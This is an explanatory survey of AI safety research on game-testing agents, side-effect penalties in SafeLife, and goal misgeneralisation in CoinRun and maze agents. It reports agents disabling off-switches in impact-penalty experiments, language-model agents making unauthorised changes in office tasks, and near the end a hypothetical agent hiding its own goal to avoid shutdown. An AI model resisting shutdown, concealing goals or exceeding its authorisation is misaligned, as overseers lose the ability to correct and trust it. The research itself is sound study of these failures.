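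In 20 separate runs of ordinary training, the agent always exploited one of two weaknesses, with either a snapshot from the left or a backhand from the right. Fuchs and colleagues therefore trained a series of agents. Each new agent earned no reward for a shot if an earlier agent had settled on the same type of shot from within two metres of the same place. This removed the reward for old strategies, whereas in hide-and-seek they had stopped working because of the other team's defence.

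Ten rounds took 14 hours on a single PC. When the researchers first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in hours of play. This is good evidence that the method finds real weaknesses, but not that it finds ones people miss. The agents also learned to score without shooting, which the researchers had not expected. This exposed a mistake in their program, which recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot.

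People still have to decide which strategies are exploits and which are good hockey. They also have to check every repair by hand. If an exploit doesn't appear in a second search, the developers may have fixed it, or the new agents may just have found something else.

An agent that plays well can be bad at finding bugs. In *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing*, Celemin (2025) gave a test level a "ghost wall" that characters could walk through. A skilled agent would rarely discover this flaw because it avoids walls. Celemin's system sends the agent to parts of the level it has seldom visited and makes it act at random more often there. If the system's confidence in its knowledge of a place is 0.2, the agent acts at random 80% of the time. With these random actions, the agent covered only about 4% more of the level, but it went through the ghost wall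 many more times.

Other testing agents use language models or the game's code. *TITAN*, the system in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), found four previously unknown bugs in two commercial online games and outperformed human testers. *CA2* (2026) describes an agent that learns from the call stack, a record of which parts of the game's code are running. Most earlier agents only tried to visit as many situations as possible.

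Researchers are also trying to automate the judgement that Fuchs and colleagues left to people. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) introduces a test in which a model is given recordings of gameplay and must describe any glitches and identify when they happen. One of the main difficulties is telling glitches from events that look strange but fit the game's design. If a recording showed a seeker gliding along on a box, for example, whether that was a glitch would depend on whether the game was designed to allow it.

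## Damage nobody asked for: the SafeLife experiments

In hide-and-seek, nobody minded where the agents left the boxes, but operators usually care what happens to the rest of the world. A shield protects only the things somebody has listed. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a game that tests whether an agent can learn to leave things alone when nobody tells it which things matter.

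### A grid of living cells

SafeLife takes place on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. The cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three living neighbours. All other cells stay as they are.

Similar actions can have very different consequences. A 2 × 2 block is stable, because each of its cells has three living neighbours. If the block loses one cell, the gap has three living neighbours and fills again at the next step. A row of three cells flips between horizontal and vertical forever, but if it loses one cell, the other two die.

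The avatar walks around the grid and can create or remove a living cell on an adjacent square. It also freezes the eight cells around it, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for reaching the exit. It loses points if its work is later undone.

Green patterns don't count towards the reward. They are often fragile, and many are beside the cells the agent has to change. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. The yellow patterns soon grow back when disturbed, so a careful agent would walk through them rather than the green ones.

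### Measuring the damage

The program runs the level with and without the agent for the same number of steps, because comparing the level's end with its beginning would also count changes that happen anyway. Spawners act at random, so the program continues both versions for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square contains a living green cell.

The damage score is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one record into the other by moving cells, a measure known as the earth mover's distance. Moving a cell by $d$ squares costs

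$$\tanh(d/5),$$

which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and never more than 1. A cell that has disappeared costs 1. An agent that destroys a green 2 × 2 block and touches nothing else therefore scores 4.

Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing. They could easily have trained agents with a penalty for disturbing green cells, but this would have shown only that an agent can avoid a harm that someone has listed.

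### Why ordinary agents did damage

The first agents learned from the game's reward alone, using a standard algorithm called PPO. On levels with red patterns to remove, the agents completed 76% of the task and did 27% of the greatest possible damage to green patterns. On levels where they only had to reach the exit, they reached it 64% of the time and did 62% of the possible damage.

Damage fell by 30–50% early in training as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, they became more efficient but no safer. Clumsiness caused some of the remaining damage, but the main cause was the reward. The agents lost no reward for crossing fragile green patterns, which are much easier to cross than yellow ones that keep growing back. Unlike the boat in *CoastRunners*, these agents were doing the job the operator wanted, and they damaged green patterns that were in the way.

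Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty that subtracted points for every cell, apart from the goals, that differed from its starting state. The table shows some of the results on levels with red patterns to remove. Yellow patterns vary so much by chance that they show about 10% damage even if the agent never touches them.

| Level | Penalty per cell | Task completed | Green damage | Yellow damage |
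|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners | 0 | 76% | 27% | – |
| No spawners | 1 | 70% | 19% | – |
| No spawners | 2 | 53% | 10% | – |
| Spawners | 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| Spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| Spawners | 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 11% |

In levels without spawners, the penalty, which was meant to prevent damage, made the agent somewhat safer but worse at its task. In levels with spawners, the agent lost points for every new yellow cell, so it destroyed the yellow patterns to bring the level closer to its starting state.

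*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife's information about side effects to train a separate safety agent, rather than adding a penalty to the main agent's reward. The safety agent can carry over to new tasks and levels.

### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that treats some changes differently from others. They observed that serious damage usually interferes with many goals at once. Spilled paint in a factory hinders every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders making any of its products. The operator's real wishes are probably among the goals affected, even if nobody wrote them down. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue other goals should therefore avoid much of the damage the operator would mind.

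Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent one or more auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. The agent doesn't pursue these goals. For each one, it learns a value $Q_i(s,a)$, the return it could get on that goal if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then did its best. In the version for SafeLife, the reward for training is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|,$$

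where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and the weight is 0.5. For simplicity, each route to the exit counts as a single action. A short route through a green pattern earns 1 but lowers the auxiliary value to 4. A careful route takes longer, so it earns 0.8, but it lowers the auxiliary value only to 9.5.

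$$\text{Short: } 1 - 0.5 \times |4 - 10| = -2 \qquad \text{Careful: } 0.8 - 0.5 \times |9.5 - 10| = 0.55$$

The agent takes the careful route. It would take the short route if the weight were below about 0.04, and it would stay where it was if the weight were above 1.6, because doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

### AUP in SafeLife

The first tests of AUP used tiny gridworlds and auxiliary goals that assigned a random reward to every state. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent could hardly learn to pursue such a goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a simpler one. An agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number, which was not designed to represent green patterns or anything else in particular, became the auxiliary reward.

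A second network then learned the auxiliary values over a million steps. The agent trained with the penalty for the remaining 3.9 million steps, while the penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. If the weight is too high too early, the agent learns to do nothing before it has learned the task.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with two ordinary algorithms (PPO and DQN), a penalty like Wainwright and Eckersley's, and a version of AUP with a cruder auxiliary goal. The table gives AUP's results relative to PPO's and describes how the simple penalty did.

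| Task | Damage with AUP | Reward with AUP | Simple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% of PPO's | Higher | Little damage, less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Less damage and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Much less damage, less reward than AUP |

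On levels where nothing moved by itself, the simple penalty often protected the green cells better than AUP did, because the agent caused every change from the starting state. AUP succeeded most clearly on the levels with spawners, where the simple penalty failed.

These figures come from agents that were trained and tested on the same eight levels, and results varied between sets of levels. In a second experiment on the easiest task, AUP with the same settings cut damage by slightly less than half, rather than by 72%, and earned 98% of PPO's reward. Damage tended to increase with the number of training levels, but AUP still caused less damage than PPO when every game used a new level.

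It is also unclear why the method works so well. In one of the earlier gridworlds, AUP needed about five auxiliary goals, but in SafeLife one was enough, and four or eight gave worse results. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern changes the value of most goals, so almost any goal would reveal the damage. This would explain why one is enough but not why more are worse. In a later post, also called *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner added that rewards alter the network during training and that it is a misconception to think of them as specifying goals, but this does not change the damage measured.

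### Compared with what?

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses small gridworlds to show how simpler comparisons fail. In one, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Agents trained with certain penalties for changing the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible.

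A penalty can instead compare the world with how it would look if the agent had never acted. In another of their gridworlds, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell off and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent kept losing points while the vase was intact. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action only with doing nothing on the same step removes the incentive to put the vase back, because the agent is penalized for saving it only once.

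But this comparison can miss delayed effects. In an off-switch test by Turner and colleagues, a switch will shut the agent down within two steps unless the agent disables it. If an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1, even though an agent that never touched the switch would lose nearly all 250. To correct this, the program has to simulate the agent doing nothing for several more steps. The version of AUP without such a simulation disabled the switch unless the weight was above 1. The SafeLife version doesn't simulate ahead either.

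Doing nothing may also be dangerous. An agent driving on a winding road will crash if it stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, compared with doing nothing, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better comparison would be a policy that follows the road, but someone has to design one for each kind of task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, call this an open problem.

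They also discuss a case where the agent should undo its own action. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the agent uses AUP's comparison and simulates what follows, it is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing it does not reduce that penalty. Krakovna and others later proposed returning to the comparison with never having acted, and rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains complete, so that it would close the door but not put a rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to achieve this may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. The reward would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and it makes no sense for tasks without an end point.

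### Relative reachability, and changes for the better

Krakovna and colleagues' own penalty, relative reachability, measures how many states of the world the agent has put out of reach. If the quickest route from state $x$ to state $y$ takes $N$ steps, the reachability $R(x;y)$ is $\gamma^N$, and if there is no route it is 0. The penalty for being in state $s_t$ when the comparison state is $s'_t$ is

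$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. If there are 100 states, all within reach from $s'_t$, and the agent's action puts 40 of them permanently out of reach, the penalty without discounting is 0.4.

A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the comparison state, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a test where the agent had to move a box out of its way, relative reachability and AUP both stopped it from pushing the box irreversibly into a corner, but the simpler penalty did not.

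In the 2019 gridworlds, AUP passed five tests and relative reachability failed two of them. This is weak evidence that AUP's measure is better, because the version of relative reachability in those tests also used a different comparison. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five with AUP's design choices. AUP is more practical in larger worlds because exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states.

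Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas AUP also penalises gains, because an agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that lets itself be shut down. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents disabled the switch when either penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted gains too.

The disadvantage is that the penalty also applies to improvements. A villager who repairs a bridge could be penalised as much as one who wrecks it. The operator can offer a larger reward for the repair, but must then list the changes that are wanted instead of those that aren't. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing and, unlike AUP, penalises only changes for the worse. The agent can then repair the bridge without penalty, but the off-switch would need some other protection.

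Lindner and colleagues describe another problem in chaotic worlds, where almost any action eventually changes the details of everything, including the weather. A penalty strong enough to prevent real damage may stop the agent from acting at all. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences, because it foresees more of the changes.

### Choosing the weight

When Turner and colleagues raised the final weight in SafeLife from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious. At still higher weights, it stopped moving entirely. Their 2019 paper suggests starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. However, the right weight may change with conditions.

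Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight change while the agent acts. The operator sets an acceptable rate of harm $\alpha$. After each step, the program observes the harm $\ell_t$ and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a harmful step ($\ell_t = 1$) raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level when one step in ten is harmful. If a high enough weight always makes the agent choose a harmless default, the long-run rate of harm cannot exceed the target.

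They compared this with a fixed weight in a gridworld where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. A step counted as harmful if the avatar entered a square with animals. When both methods did harm on about 22.5% of steps, the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62. In a pair of shorter runs, the adjustable weight led to fewer animals harmed in summer than the fixed weight (61 compared with 88) but more in winter (55 compared with 19). The method controls how often harm occurs, and in these runs it did not reduce the total, which was 116 animals compared with 107 for the fixed weight.

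Overman and Bayati also tested their method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which a character can lie, steal and kill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated actions for their value in the game, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated them on ethical grounds such as honesty and fairness. An action's penalty was the total difference between the five copies' ratings of it and their ratings of the least harmful option. In one game, a target of 15% reduced the rate of avoidable violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the reward. In another, a target of 10% reduced the rate from 30% to 8.2%, but the reward fell by about a quarter.

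The adjustable weight loses an advantage of AUP, which needs no list of harms, because something has to recognise each harm soon after it happens. In the text adventures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this using a list of 13 kinds of violation. Overman and Bayati say that controlling a long-run rate is a poor way to prevent very rare disasters.

### Whose options?

A more basic objection is that AUP directly protects only the agent's own options, and other people's only indirectly. The villager may be able to flatten a neighbour's bean field without affecting any of its own auxiliary goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises this objection and proposes an agent that can pursue its own objective only within a constraint that protects others from harm. This would protect the bean field if the constraint covers the neighbour's interests.

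Language-model agents also cause side effects, including in office software, where they have no avatar. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Of the runs that achieved the requested goal, 12.8% still included unauthorised changes, which a check for task completion alone would have missed.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes an action gate for such agents. The gate sorts actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and by default asks for permission before any action in the three least reversible classes. A change to a file isn't fully reversible even if a copy was saved, because restoring the copy can erase a colleague's later work.

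## Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward: CoinRun and the misleading guide

In SafeLife, the agents damaged green patterns because their reward did not cover the patterns, and in *CoastRunners* the score favoured circling over finishing. The reward in CoinRun, a simple platform game, has no such flaw. The avatar starts at the left end of a level, and the agent has to get it past monsters and other obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin is all the operator wants and the only thing that earns a reward.

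*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) is an early version of the paper in which Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralisation. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated CoinRun levels. The agent could not simply memorise a route, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach, it still dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

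### How often the agent missed the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It reached the coin in 59.13% of them. This is weak evidence of partial success, because a program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, reached the coin in 55.50%, as the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one recording, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues scored their agents differently from Koch and colleagues, so the two papers' rates are not comparable.

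Shah and colleagues found more direct evidence when they trained their own CoinRun agents and then made the coin invisible. Average reward hardly changed. It would have fallen a good deal if the agents had been steering towards the coin.

### Why the reward could not settle the matter

Let $R$ be the reward for reaching the coin and $R'$ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. In every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, so every policy earns the same under $R$ as under $R'$. Which goal the agent learns therefore depends on which is easier to learn with its network and training program. Moving right is a very simple goal, and Koch and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal if it is simpler than the real one, easier to predict, or rewarded more often along the way.

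An operator might expect a few unusual levels to solve the problem. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and lies somewhere else in 2% of levels. An agent that always goes right then loses at most

$$0.02 \times 1 = 0.02$$

of the available reward per level on average. The real loss is smaller, because the agent will run into some of the moved coins by accident. If it misses 44.5% of them, like the simple program that Armstrong and colleagues tested, it loses at most 0.02 × 0.445, or about 0.009. An agent that still dies in one level out of twenty has more to gain from learning to dodge monsters than from learning about coins.

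This argument shows that training can produce an agent that simply goes right, but not that it must. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels reduced the share of levels in which the agent ran past it to the end by about two thirds. In CoinRun, a small loss of reward was enough to change the goal of most of the agent's behaviour, but the share of levels needed was quite different in other games.

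### Cheese, gems, keys and shields

Koch and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where cheese always lay in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner.

In both games, the agent learned to pursue a direction or a place instead of an object. To rule out location as a goal, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it almost always went to the star. This was a mistake only if the operator wanted gems rather than yellow things, and the training reward was the same for both goals.

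In the game Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest and the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so a maze with ten keys and five chests had five useless keys. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which it was already carrying. Even in training, collecting keys was never a perfect substitute for opening chests, because the agent earned nothing for a key until it used it to open one.

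An agent can also change its own circumstances. In a gridworld by Shah and colleagues, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. The researchers trained it in games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it gathered fewer apples. The researchers had changed only the length of the game. Agents trained in games of 100 steps had seen worlds without monsters, and they did almost as well as agents trained in games of 200.

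### The guide who went the wrong way

Researchers arranged these situations to see whether an agent would pursue the wrong goal. The best-known case in a three-dimensional world came from a project with a different purpose, in which agents learned by watching others. Shah and colleagues say they did not design this example.

The agent had to move its avatar around obstacles and visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from game to game. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost some for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert avatar often accompanied it, visiting the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappearing partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the order and continue alone. Following the expert earned no reward in itself, but the agent was also trained to predict where the expert was, which may have made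 following easier to learn.

The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the guide while its total reward fell further below zero. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random, and standing still would usually have earned 0 or 1.

The agent's observations included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to tell that something was wrong. But training was over, so losing reward no longer changed the policy and was only another input to it. During training, an agent that stayed close behind its expert would seldom have lost reward, so it had little opportunity to learn what a loss meant about the guide. A policy that abandons a bad guide would have received about the same reward in training as one that never does.

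The researchers would have liked the agent to follow the guide to the first spheres, notice the penalty, and start exploring for itself. A larger penalty for wrong spheres would probably not have produced this behaviour, because in training the surest way to avoid the penalty was to stay with the expert. The team that built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn when to follow.

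### Wrong goal or lost competence?

An agent that fails in a new situation may only have lost its skill. When Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When the same agent followed the misleading guide, it still found its way around obstacles and kept up with its partner, so its skill was intact. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison in CoinRun, where changing the contrast of the image is enough to make the agent play badly.

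Koch and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately. They recorded a failure of competence if the avatar died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and a failure of goal if it reached the end without the coin. A low score alone would not distinguish between the two.

The researchers ran the formal test, which compares goal-directed with goalless explanations of a path, on a grid of 20 × 20 squares. One set of paths led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and the test gave a 99.99% probability that these were goal-directed. Paths in another set wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorised route, and for these the probability was only 7%. However, the researchers wrote the rules for both sets themselves, to imitate the two kinds of failure. The result shows that the formula can separate clear cases, but gives little evidence of how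 well the formula would work on a trained agent in a large world.

Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of the intended task if it can learn to do it well with a little extra training. They call this definition provisional, since there is no agreed amount of training that counts as "a little".

### Tests that pull the candidate goals apart

Moving the coin shows whether the agent learned to reach the coin or to go right. An agent that goes right might be heading for the wall at the end of the level, or it might just be moving right until something stops it. To find out which, Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept going through it every time.

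The agent's network has a second output besides the policy. This output, called the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the policy. Its estimate was highest just before the wall and fell once the avatar had passed through. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The operator wanted the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and the policy had learned to move right. An operator who inspected only the critic would have predicted that the avatar would stop at the wall.

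For each of these tests, someone had to think of two goals and build a level where they led to different places. A test can rule out only the goals that the tester has thought of.

### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for goals inside the network of an agent from the same group of maze experiments. Turner, whose penalty for side effects appeared in the SafeLife experiments, supervised the work. In the agent's training mazes, the cheese had always been somewhere in a 5 × 5 area at the top right.

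The researchers first examined about 5,000 new mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner at a junction. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "go to the corner" is a poor description of this agent. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, predicted its choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes. For routes of the same length, the agent was more likely to head for the cheese when it was closer in a straight line.

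About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of these, the high numbers appeared where the cheese was. To check that these channels affected the agent's moves, the researchers replaced the numbers in them with numbers recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

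They could then redirect the agent without retraining it. When they set one number in one channel to +5.5, out of 32,768 at that layer, the agent often walked towards the part of the maze that number corresponded to and ignored the real cheese. In another experiment, they recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent then behaved much as if the cheese were not there.

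This control had limits. The researchers measured how likely the agent was to take each step of the direct path to a target. On small mazes, this averaged 0.647 per step with an edit to one channel and 0.695 with edits to all 11. At 0.65 per step, an agent has about a 1% chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong turn. Targets far from the route to the top right were even harder to steer the agent to. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must contain other cheese-tracking parts that nobody found. Some edits also worked in only one direction. Adding the difference that represented cheese, for example, did not make the agent more drawn to it.

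For an operator, the study is more useful for checking a suspicion about an agent than for fixing the agent. It confirmed that the network tracked the cheese even in mazes where the agent walked past it, which counting successes could not have shown. But the researchers already knew to look for the cheese and the corner.

### Old goals that survive new training

An operator who discovers that an agent has learned a wrong goal will probably train it further. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied the effects of such training. The agents learned to reach an object of one colour and shape in a small maze, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a second object. The researchers then had 108 agents choose between two objects in 276 pairings, many of which included colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

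Each agent's choices were surprisingly consistent. Giving each object a single score per agent predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairings. Agents also continued to favor features of the first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked those features.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose this level is 4 and all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red 2 and diamond 2. If the second goal is a red cross, it starts with a value of 2 from its colour, so training adds 1 to red and 1 to cross:

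| | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red diamond | Red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After the second stage | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The agent now does well at its latest task, but it values the old goal more. The model turns values into probabilities, with an extra 1 for reaching neither object, so the agent would choose the red diamond with a probability of

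$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^4 + 1} \approx 73\%.$$

The full model lets some features count for more than others and training on one feature affect another. With 57 settings shared by all agents, it fitted the choices of 298 agents better than the simpler alternatives. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order matters less than the example suggests. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one kind of network in one kind of maze.

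In these mazes, the agents usually favoured shape over colour, whereas the agent trained on yellow gems had favoured colour. A pattern found in one set of agents may therefore not hold for another.

### Levels chosen by an adversary

The most direct remedy is more varied training, which worked well in CoinRun. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, the agents learned to find coins anywhere. The training levels did not have to cover every position, but someone had to know to vary the coin's position.

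Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried to have a program find the revealing levels. They measure a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ by its regret, which is how far its expected return $V$ falls short of the best possible:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead minimises the policy's largest regret on any level, as if an adversary chose the levels. The table compares two invented policies when the coin is away from its usual place in 2% of levels and a perfect agent would earn 1 in every level.

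| Policy | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Average return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, always goes right | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Slightly clumsy, goes to the coin | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Ordinary training favours the agent that ignores the coin, but minimax regret strongly favours the agent that seeks it, even when the coin has been moved in only one level in a million.

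Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this. Training always stops slightly short of the best possible result, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than $\varepsilon$, ordinary training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. Training for minimax regret rules out such a policy. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, including any it meets later.

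An adversary that only tried to lower the agent's score would be less useful, because it could keep choosing unsolvable levels, from which the agent learns nothing. Such levels produce no regret, because the agent's return and the best possible return are both zero.

The researchers tested the idea in three gridworlds: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. In their training programs, the adversary collects levels with high estimated regret, and the agent practises on them. The more advanced program also makes small random changes to these levels to produce similar ones.

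Ordinary training needed about 10% revealing levels in the mix to succeed in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every adversarial method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The most advanced method succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

That result depended on a program that could calculate the best possible return for each level, which is feasible for a small maze but rarely for a complex world. Without it, the adversary had to estimate the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. This failed in Keys and Chests, where the agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests. The adversary therefore estimated the best possible return on those levels as too low and calculated little regret. With this estimate, the advanced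 program did worse than ordinary training.

The method also assumes that the reward is still correct in the unusual levels the adversary finds, but these may well include situations the reward's designer never considered.

### Asking a person

If the training levels fit several goals, an agent could keep track of all of them and ask a person when they conflict. Armstrong and colleagues tested a version of this in CoinRun. Their program let the agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and compared the observations with those from the training levels. It then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a picture representing each reward and chose the one for reaching the coin.

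After further training on the chosen reward, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. An agent that asked nobody and pursued the average of the two rewards reached it in 65.42%. In one test level where the ordinary agent had stayed at the wall, the new agent went back for the coin. The improvement required only one answer from a person, but the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The company that developed and tested the algorithm owns it, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

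Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work by Trinh and others (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, at a penalty. This could help when no training level separates the goals, but it depends on what the agent treats as unfamiliar. A coin in the middle of a level looks new, but a misleading guide may look just like a good one until it goes to a wrong sphere. Shah and colleagues add that an agent that acts only when the same action serves all its candidate goals may be too cautious to be useful.

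### Goals that no level has ruled out

Suppose an agent has collected the coin in a million varied levels. Its behavior is consistent with the goal "reach the coin", but if every coin was yellow, it is also consistent with "reach the yellow thing". If no level had two coins, we also can't tell what the agent would do when there are two. Adding more levels can rule out some alternative goals, but for any finite set of levels, one can describe another goal that earns the same reward in all of them and leads to different behavior in other levels.

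This objection also applies to minimax regret, because its guarantee covers only the levels that the adversary can produce. If the software cannot draw a red coin, for example, the adversary cannot test the agent on one. In one variant of the experiments, the training mix contained no revealing levels, and the method still worked, but only because the adversary's random changes could create them.

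The objection is logically correct, but it doesn't show that agents will learn the rival goals. Most of these goals are contrived, and the agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of a level did generalise as intended. The dangerous ones are simple goals that happen to fit everything in training, such as moving right or following a partner. An operator can look for these by listing what stayed the same throughout training and then testing the agent with those things changed.

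As an example outside games, Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's dinners with friends. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings the way the user prefers, and no one would notice until the user wanted a video call. They also imagine an agent that has its own goal but knows its operators would shut it down for acting on it. This agent would behave exactly as intended in training, so varying the levels might not expose the goal. The researchers suggest examining the agent's internal workings as one possible defence.

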